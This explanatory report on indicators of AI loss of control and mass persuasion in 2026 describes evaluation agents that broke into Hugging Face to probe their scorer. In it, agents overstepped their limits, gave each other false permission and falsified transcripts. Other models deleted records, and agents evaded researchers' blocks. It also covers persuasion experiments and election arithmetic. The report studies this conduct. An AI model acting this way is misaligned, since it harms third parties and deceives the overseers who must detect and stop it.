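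| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | Email scripts that never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Loss of control | Probably loss of control |
| *The Missing Boundary* | Loss of control | Not loss of control |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Arguable | Not loss of control |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not loss of control | Not loss of control |

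Because definitions of losing control differ, two people can agree on every fact about 2026 and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. The definition in *The Missing Boundary* is the easiest to audit, because an investigator can check what changed without relying on a model's account of its reasons. But it leaves out blocked attempts, which are useful warnings. The UN panel's definition is harder to apply but closer to what people worry about, which is whether they can intervene.

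### Could a system keep itself running?

A developer can normally end an agent's work by switching off the computers it runs on. That would no longer be enough if a model could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running, which researchers call self-replication. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute tracks this ability, among others. The institute's RepliBench tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, copy out a model's weights, install them elsewhere and stay there for a long time.

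Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. But the institute found these improvements only in controlled, simplified environments, and many of the tasks use simulated services, such as payment processors and cloud providers.

Because these tests are easier than the real task, they are better at ruling out an ability than at proving it, and UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could carry out the whole process. Suppose replication takes four stages and a model succeeds at each one 60 percent of the time. It would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13) and have about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But an average of 60 percent can also mean that the model always passes some tasks and always fails others, such as a bank's identity check,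 in which case more attempts wouldn't help. The score on the hardest stage is therefore a better indicator than the average.

Self-replication would also require a model to work unsupervised for a long time. The institute found that by 2025 models completed more than 40 percent of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5 percent in late 2023. Models have since completed much longer tasks.

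The ability to automate AI research matters because people will see less of how a new system gets its goals if earlier models do most of the work of building it. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections*, warns that without people in the process, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that a system has the intended objective.

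Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, with people supervising. The company's own models made these ratings, so they need an outside check. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which can be consistent with such a rapid rise in Claude's share. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35). To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. This calculation is too simple, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, but it shows that AI's share of research can grow a lot before the pace changes much. Anyone who waits for the pace to double could therefore miss a large shift in who does the research.

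In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in its strict sense, though they were improving in relevant areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, repeats that judgement but cites the February report for it, so it adds little evidence about the newer models.

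METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. METR looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

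METR's assessment is unusually valuable because METR had access to the companies' best internal models and to confidential information. But a company could have withdrawn without public notice, and METR acknowledges that its need for good working relations affected some decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

### Will it act against instructions?

A model that could replicate itself might never do so against its developer's wishes, so people also need evidence of what models tend to do. Some of that evidence comes from laboratory tests. According to the news outlet Rudaw, a preliminary report by the UN panel noted that AI systems in controlled settings had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that a model can resist shutdown, but not how often it would in ordinary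 use.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents misbehaving and scores them for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception. Twenty-five cases have elements of both, and in five of these the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the 25 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

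Incident counts are easy to misread. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, only about 8 percent above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. More people using agents, or more people reporting what agents do, could account for the difference. Incidents per million hours of agents' work, measured the same way each month, would be a more useful figure.

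Hindustan Times also reports an August study in which UK AISI recorded 19 actions where AI models used social engineering, or manipulating people to get a result. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The gap is hard to interpret without knowing how many chances each model had.

A model's tendencies can also change greatly with the setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test, built after the break-in, that measures how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during the kind of evaluation that led to the incident. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A reassuring result from the public product may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in an internal experiment with fewer safeguards.

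OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found an earlier sign. During one run, attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped the agents score well. A rising rate of such behaviour during training is probably one of the best tendency indicators, since it appears before anyone outside the company is at risk, but someone has to be monitoring for it at the time.

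### What happened at Hugging Face

The evaluation that led to the break-in tested whether agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the required way, but the agents seldom gave up on them.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them, more than half, went on to join the attack on another company, Hugging Face. If the "tens of thousands" of agents numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent took part in the exchange.

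The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

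The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
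| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the people in charge don't know about the messages |
| 8 July | Evaluations are running again, and agents re-establish contact |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
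| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the unauthorised activity. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) points out that the company learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

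It's less clear who regained control. Wijk and colleagues report that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they don't know why so many ended then. The main attack may therefore have stopped without anyone deciding to stop it. Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI began shutting down the remaining evaluations on 19 July and later isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible.

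The independent investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied the week of 7 July, and relied heavily on AI tools to read transcripts that were too long for people to finish. They did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or check the claims in the company's report. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

### Other incidents in 2026

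Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that happened during cybersecurity evaluations. In each, someone had mistakenly left a model connected to the internet. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping. In a third, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. Anthropic disclosed these three at the end of July, although the earliest dated from April. In the fourth, an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on another organisation's system after trying and failing to abort the task.

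Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* also reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May after a similar configuration mistake, and that an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. El Cronista reports that speakers at a September conference said independent researchers, not the technology companies, had discovered the Australian breaches. If they are right, OpenAI's own monitoring missed the incident, and the delay in detecting it matters more than any harm done at a statistics portal.

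In October the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave about 40 agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the mathematics test. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up, and tried more than 200 times to reach protected records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one again, and they looked for other routes after the researchers blocked direct access.

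Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Of all these cases, this one looks most like resistance to correction. But the agents disobeyed one human wish while following orders to keep going.

Some suspected AI incidents turn out to have other causes. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary repeated an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations instead pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. An unexplained failure is weak evidence that people are losing control of AI unless records tie it to an AI system.

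### Human error, or early loss of control?

The case for human error is strong. OpenAI ran its evaluation with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it already used elsewhere. The company says the monitoring system it had by late August, after studying the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to stop. The UN panel itself says the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. On this reading, companies gave powerful tools an impossible job and a way out, and the remedy is better engineering.

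Early accounts also supported a harmless explanation of the agents' behaviour. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were not explicitly hacking and may not have considered the work cheating. A Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The records published in August make that harder to maintain. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and carried on. One held back, then continued when another agent gave it permission that it had no authority to give. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the UN panel calls this malicious conduct because the agents identified the actions as unauthorised, took them and tried to hide them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified, on a small scale, some part of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. METR's list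 of incidents had no case of an agent effectively erasing evidence. Partial falsification is less serious than that, but it is a step towards it.

Other agents refused. Some wrote that the attack was unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Supporters of either reading can cite this. Training had evidently given some agents limits that held under pressure, but the same training produced hundreds of others that joined in. OpenAI could not have known beforehand which agents would refuse.

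The two readings differ most in what they imply about the future. If human error explains the incidents, better isolation and monitoring should make them rare, even as models improve. If the incidents happen because training produces systems that pursue a score by any available means, better models will find ways around better barriers. The UN panel worries that today's safeguards may not work once agents can understand and plan around them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be at least bounded loss of control. However, this is one executive's forecast, and the July incident doesn't show how soon AI systems will be able to do this.

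Stix and colleagues give a reason not to choose between the readings. They expect AI systems eventually to have enough access, permissions and abilities to cause a catastrophe, which either misaligned goals or a malfunction could then trigger. How much access people give to AI is therefore also an indicator. A bank that lets an agent move money without approval has increased the risk, even if the underlying model has never misbehaved.

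The computer scientist Stuart Russell says "significant loss of control events" are already happening, since the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. This is fair if it means people were temporarily not in charge, but nobody has reported that OpenAI tried to stop its agents and failed. Most of the 2026 cases seem to be what Stix and colleagues call deviations. Human mistakes made them possible, but the agents' behaviour is still evidence of a tendency that better isolation would contain but not remove.

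### When nobody can take a model back

OpenAI could isolate the weights of the model mainly responsible because it held them. If an outsider has a copy, the developer can no longer monitor, correct or switch off that copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't undo the decision, and a company whose weights are stolen can't recover them once the thief has made more copies.

The open-model lag is how long models that anyone can download take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated it at about four months in May 2026, and UK AISI put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks in July. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those its agents used to break into Hugging Face. With a lag of four to seven months from the break-in, open models would reach those capabilities between November 2026 and February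 2027.

That range is rough. The main model in the attack was an internal one, whereas such comparisons usually start from released models, so the real delay could be longer. Developers of open models could also stop publishing them. Running hundreds of agents at once on a large downloaded model still takes a lot of expensive hardware, so criminal groups and governments would have this capability well before most individuals did.

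The lag between closed and open models limits how long defenders have to prepare. If hospitals and power companies need a year to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find, and an open model catches up in four months, they are exposed for eight months to anyone who can run the open model. A shorter lag is a bad sign even if the best closed model hasn't improved. If someone steals a closed model's weights, there is no lag, so the security of those weights is a separate indicator.

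Open models also have benefits. Outside researchers can study them closely, and organisations without access to the best closed models can use them to look for flaws in their own systems. These may be good reasons to publish many models, but they have to be weighed before publication because it can't be undone.

People could also give up control intentionally, for example by releasing a highly autonomous system, as the Singapore Consensus notes. Trajectory Labs could end its experiment when it wanted to, but someone could give an open model on rented computers the same instruction never to stop, and no AI developer would be able to shut the agents down.

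### What separates a capable system from an uncontrolled one?

The two most direct signs that people are losing control of an AI system are how long its unauthorised actions go unnoticed and what happens when someone tries to stop them. High scores for self-replication or AI research show that a system is capable, which is a reason to prepare, but a very capable system can still be under control if people know what it is doing and it stops when they tell it to.

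The 2026 readings are poor by the first measure. OpenAI took eight days to detect an attack on another company. An attack by a self-replicating system would have been much harder to deal with after that long. If its copies doubled every day, one copy would have become 256. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

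The second measure is more reassuring so far. OpenAI's account includes no attempt by the agents to copy their own model to outside computers, and OpenAI appears to have been able to end the evaluations once it understood the problem. The October experiment is a partial exception, because agents looked for new routes after people blocked the first one. It would be justified to treat the risk as serious if people knew what a system was doing and tried but failed to stop it, even if the system had done almost no damage. An open model that could keep copies of itself running would be worse, because no developer would be in a position to try to stop it.

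A major limitation of detection times is that they cover only incidents that someone has found. Developers could estimate how many they miss by having a trusted team stage unauthorised activity without warning the people who monitor the agents. If the monitors caught eight of ten staged incidents, and real ones were equally easy to spot, the company would have missed about two real incidents for every eight it had found. Real ones may be harder to spot, since some of the agents in July were trying to hide what they did.

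## When does AI persuasion become a danger to a whole society?

An AI system that stays under its owners' control can still change a society if they use it to change what people believe. The phrase "superhuman mass persuasion" combines several claims that need separate evidence. A model might out-argue ordinary people but not professionals. It might change what people say they think without changing how they vote or spend their money. The change might fade within weeks. Few people might be willing to talk to the model at all, and finding them could cost more than a television campaign.

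### Effect per dollar

Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion concerns its effect per dollar, such as how many people change their vote for each dollar a campaign spends. The same measure turned upside down is the cost of one changed mind:

cost per changed mind = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people who change their minds

Being good at debate improves only the share. Suppose a brilliant speaker changes the mind of one listener in ten, but getting each listener into the room costs $20. A dull advert changes one viewer in 1,000 and costs five cents per viewer. The speaker then costs $200 per changed mind and the advert $50. (These figures are invented.)

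Karnofsky thinks a large fall in this cost would also be a warning of worse dangers, such as an AI system manipulating its developer's staff into helping it get around security.

Many tests measure something easier than whether AI changes people's minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for rating its o1 model a medium risk mainly because raters found its messages persuasive. People's opinion of a message rarely predicts whether it changes minds. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models tried to change the vote of another AI model playing a voter. Nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time, but this is weak evidence about human voters.

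### Better than which people?

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and UK AISI, led three of the main experiments on people, so much of the evidence comes from one team. The most recent, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared leading models with people with proven skill at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

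| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on topics they had helped choose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
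| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best persuaders could win £1,000, so they had good reason to try. Coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their results were about a point better with coaching, which could be chance (p = .20). Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

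The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was.

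"Superhuman" is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI text, but a real campaigner can paste in prepared arguments. Debaters and canvassers also normally speak aloud to their audience. A friend or family doctor may be more persuasive than any stranger, but a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down to make the contest fair.

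Older models did less well in comparisons with videos. In late 2024, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher in an experiment with 5,198 people. Both raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to listen and build rapport, which later work suggests is not the best strategy for AI.

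### More facts, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In it, 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The study compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect 27 percent larger than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

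Personal information about the listener added less than half a point, much less than people worried about targeted manipulation tend to assume. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The final stages of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

Access to the largest models may not matter much either. When the team paired a small open model with a helper that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, the model's persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive model may therefore not need to get past a large developer's safeguards.

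The fact-heavy strategy also produced more falsehoods. Across all conversations, 81 percent of claims were accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, 78 percent of claims were accurate with other strategies, but only 62 percent were when it was instructed to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations the team could identify, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, probably because a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of true ones. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". But listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many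 of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to (r = 0.05).

### Do the changes last, and do people act on them?

Several studies agree fairly well on how quickly the effect fades.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36 to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | About 40% |
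| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters and canvassers | Five to ten months | 14% |

The last row comes from a follow-up in September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Voters' preferences may respond in a similar way. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects on voters' preferences were larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result might be different in a real campaign.

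The effect of a persuasive conversation fades, but a campaign can avoid most of that by talking to people just before they vote. Anyone who wanted to change a society's beliefs permanently would have to keep talking to people, and it is unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

In one of two experiments that measured what people did, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI still had a detectable effect on donations.

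In the second, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Giving facts about the issue, the strategy that changes opinions best, was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures.

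The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers therefore warn against using opinions to predict behaviour. The warning is fair, but their first study compared only 15 conditions, so the true correlation between opinion change and signatures could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who disagreed, while signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. An election campaign could use the second effect to get its supporters to vote without changing anyone's mind.

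### What a vote costs

Chen and colleagues ran roughly the test that Karnofsky proposed, which compares AI with the known cost of changing a vote. Karnofsky and Kalla commented on each other's drafts, so the two projects were not independent. The researchers bought adverts from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to chat with a bot. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which the AI cost about five cents. Assuming that one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change, each changed vote costs $74. Paying people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that changing a vote with video adverts costs $100.

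Chatbots look cheaper in this comparison because the team reduced the effect measured in surveys for adverts but not for chatbots. The team asked 12 experts how much of an advert's survey effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14 percent, but the team used the lowest, 1 percent, because real campaigns often have very small effects. If both methods kept 14 percent of their effect, a vote would cost about $7 with adverts and between about $340 and $530 with chatbots. The right reduction for chatbots may be smaller, because people who choose to talk to one are presumably paying attention, but these figures don't show which method is cheaper.

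Almost all the cost of a conversation with the bot comes from finding someone to take part, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce it. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the adverts offering a dollar sent the bot two or more messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

### When 7,500 people decide an election

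Suppose a campaign targets ten million adults, 5 percent of them talk to its chatbot, 3 percent of those change their view, and half of the changes last until the vote.

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 7,500

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. If 7,500 of his voters there had switched to his opponent, the result would have been reversed, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. If 7,500 Georgians who stayed at home had voted for his opponent instead, the margin would have shrunk by only 7,500 and Biden would still have won. If a campaign persuaded 7,500 people spread evenly over the United States, only about 240 of them would live in Georgia. In the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, the margin was over a million votes, so 7,500 people would not have changed the result.

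The 5 percent is the most doubtful figure. Chen and colleagues' paid adverts had a response rate of just under 1 percent, which would reduce the result to about 1,300 people. The assumption about fading matters less if the conversations take place on the last day, when nearly all 15,000 changed minds would still count. Money isn't much of an obstacle, since half a million conversations at $3.68 each would cost under $2 million, if a campaign could find that many people at the same price.

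A rival with an equally good chatbot could cancel the effect. AI persuasion is therefore most likely to decide a close election when one side can reach the right voters and the other can't respond in time.

### From a changed mind to a catastrophe

A stolen election kills nobody by itself, so it would not meet the cutoffs for deaths. Persuasion could lead to something worse by three main routes, and the evidence for each mostly covers the early steps.

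| Route | Steps with experimental evidence | Steps these experiments did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing an election | Models change opinions and preferences between candidates | Reaching enough voters, overcoming a rival's chatbot, and a winner who then causes great harm or can't be removed |
| Recruiting helpers | Models get people to sign petitions and give away small sums | Getting someone to break the law or take a serious risk, and keeping it secret |
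| Manipulating officials | Models change the views of members of the public | Changing the mind of an official who has other advisers, and a disastrous decision that follows from it |

Campaigns and covert influence operations are reportedly already attempting the first route by using AI to hold text conversations with voters. What the winner does after the election depends much more on courts, armies and parliaments than on chatbots.

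Recruitment differs from an election because a recruiter needs very few people. Vermeer's team at RAND thought an AI would need human help to cause extinction, but average effects are a poor guide to whether it could get that help. If one person in 100,000 would agree to do something dangerous, an AI could find about ten of them in a million conversations, while an experiment with a few thousand participants would probably find none. The £1 donations and petition signatures are therefore weak evidence for or against an AI's ability to recruit helpers.

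Officials' knowledge of an issue gives them some protection against AI persuasion. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). But an official who uses a model every day, as a nuclear staff officer might, is easier to reach because they are already willing to listen to it. UK AISI has also recorded models manipulating people to get a result, although this is weak evidence about whether an official would fall for it.

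### Why might very little happen?

Sceptics can point to a long record of campaigns that changed few minds. Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. By the time of a general election, most people have firm views, and they don't think about politics much. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than persuasive skill, and that few people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot unless paid.

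People can also resist a persuader they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions about economics over three turns when they saw it as politically biased. But just knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to make little difference. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was about as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

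The sceptics are probably right about a campaign that has to attract strangers to a new chatbot, but their argument is weaker for a company whose chatbot is already popular. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to such chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Suppose half of the ten million adults in the example used the same assistant, and it changed the views of one user in 200. That would be 25,000 people, more than three times as many as the campaign reached, at almost no extra cost. A rival campaign could not easily answer the assistant's arguments, because it would not see the private conversations in which they were made.

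AI persuasion becomes a danger to a whole society mainly when one actor has both a persuasive model and an audience that already uses it. Outsiders could look for signs of this by asking the main chatbots the same political questions every month and checking whether the answers start to favour one side. This test would miss a chatbot that treated some users differently, so the testers would also need to pose as different kinds of users.

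When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic both banned political persuasion. Such bans favour those willing to break the rules. Lifting them would let every campaign compete, but would also make it easier to turn money into votes. Karnofsky thinks allowing political persuasion widely might sometimes be better.

### Is manipulation on the official lists?

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* but dropped it in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September, adding harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Its threshold is a model that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built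 on its research into how AI manipulates people.

Industry and regulators also differ over manipulation. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum's list of threats on which its members agree includes all of these except manipulation. OpenAI signed the European code, so it has agreed to assess a risk that it no longer tracks under its own framework, though it could restore persuasion when it rewrites the framework.

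OpenAI's reasons fit much of the evidence, since the harm depends on who uses a model and how many people it reaches, neither of which can be measured by a test before release. But monitoring for misuse works only if the developer can see the conversations and wants to stop the manipulation. The developer can't see them when someone runs an open model on their own computer. And if a developer slants its own chatbot's answers, the monitors work for the company doing the manipulating.

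## How high must a reading be before the risk counts as serious?

Words such as "meaningful" leave company thresholds open to dispute. One way to set a clearer threshold is to start from the decision that depends on it. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on estimates of AI risk, told Marcus that people care about the probability of doom only "as it relates to specific decisions". People will make larger sacrifices to reduce that probability if they think it is high, and may see no reason to slow AI down if they think it is tiny.

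In a comment under Marcus's essay, Englander recommends that, before estimating anything, people work out the cutoffs at which their choices would change. If they would make the same choices at any probability from 10 to 90 percent, and every plausible estimate falls within that range, they don't need a more precise estimate.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a developer is considering two measures that would each halve the chance of it. A measure is worth its cost if:

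chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × damage > cost of the measure

A filter that costs $50 million passes this test if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000 (0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $50 million). A pause that costs $5 billion passes only if the chance is above 1 in 10. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 9 percent should therefore both choose the filter and reject the pause. The figures are invented, and people may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, but the same risk can be serious enough to justify one response and not another.

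### Measuring risk, or something easier

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare thresholds based on training computation, a model's capabilities and the risk itself. Computation is the easiest to measure, and developers can predict it before training starts. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But computation is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination. Capabilities are a better guide, and a risk threshold measures the danger directly.

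They consider risk thresholds more principled. A capability threshold may be set on a capability that turns out to be harmless, and a company with separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other without noticing. If it expresses both risks in expected deaths or dollars, it can compare them. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable after all.

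The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) similarly finds that, for biology, risk thresholds measure the right thing but are difficult to apply reliably.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first set a limit on how much risk is tolerable. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. After that, it would mainly test for that capability. The risk estimate would inform decisions but not determine them. For example, an estimate above the limit might require the company to notify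 its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

This arrangement is sensible, but it can hide the unreliability of the risk estimates it is meant to work around. If the risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, and its precise wording will make it look more reliable than it is.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues report that companies still use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, and often leave out factors such as who might attack and with what resources.

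### What other industries tolerate

In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 20 years.

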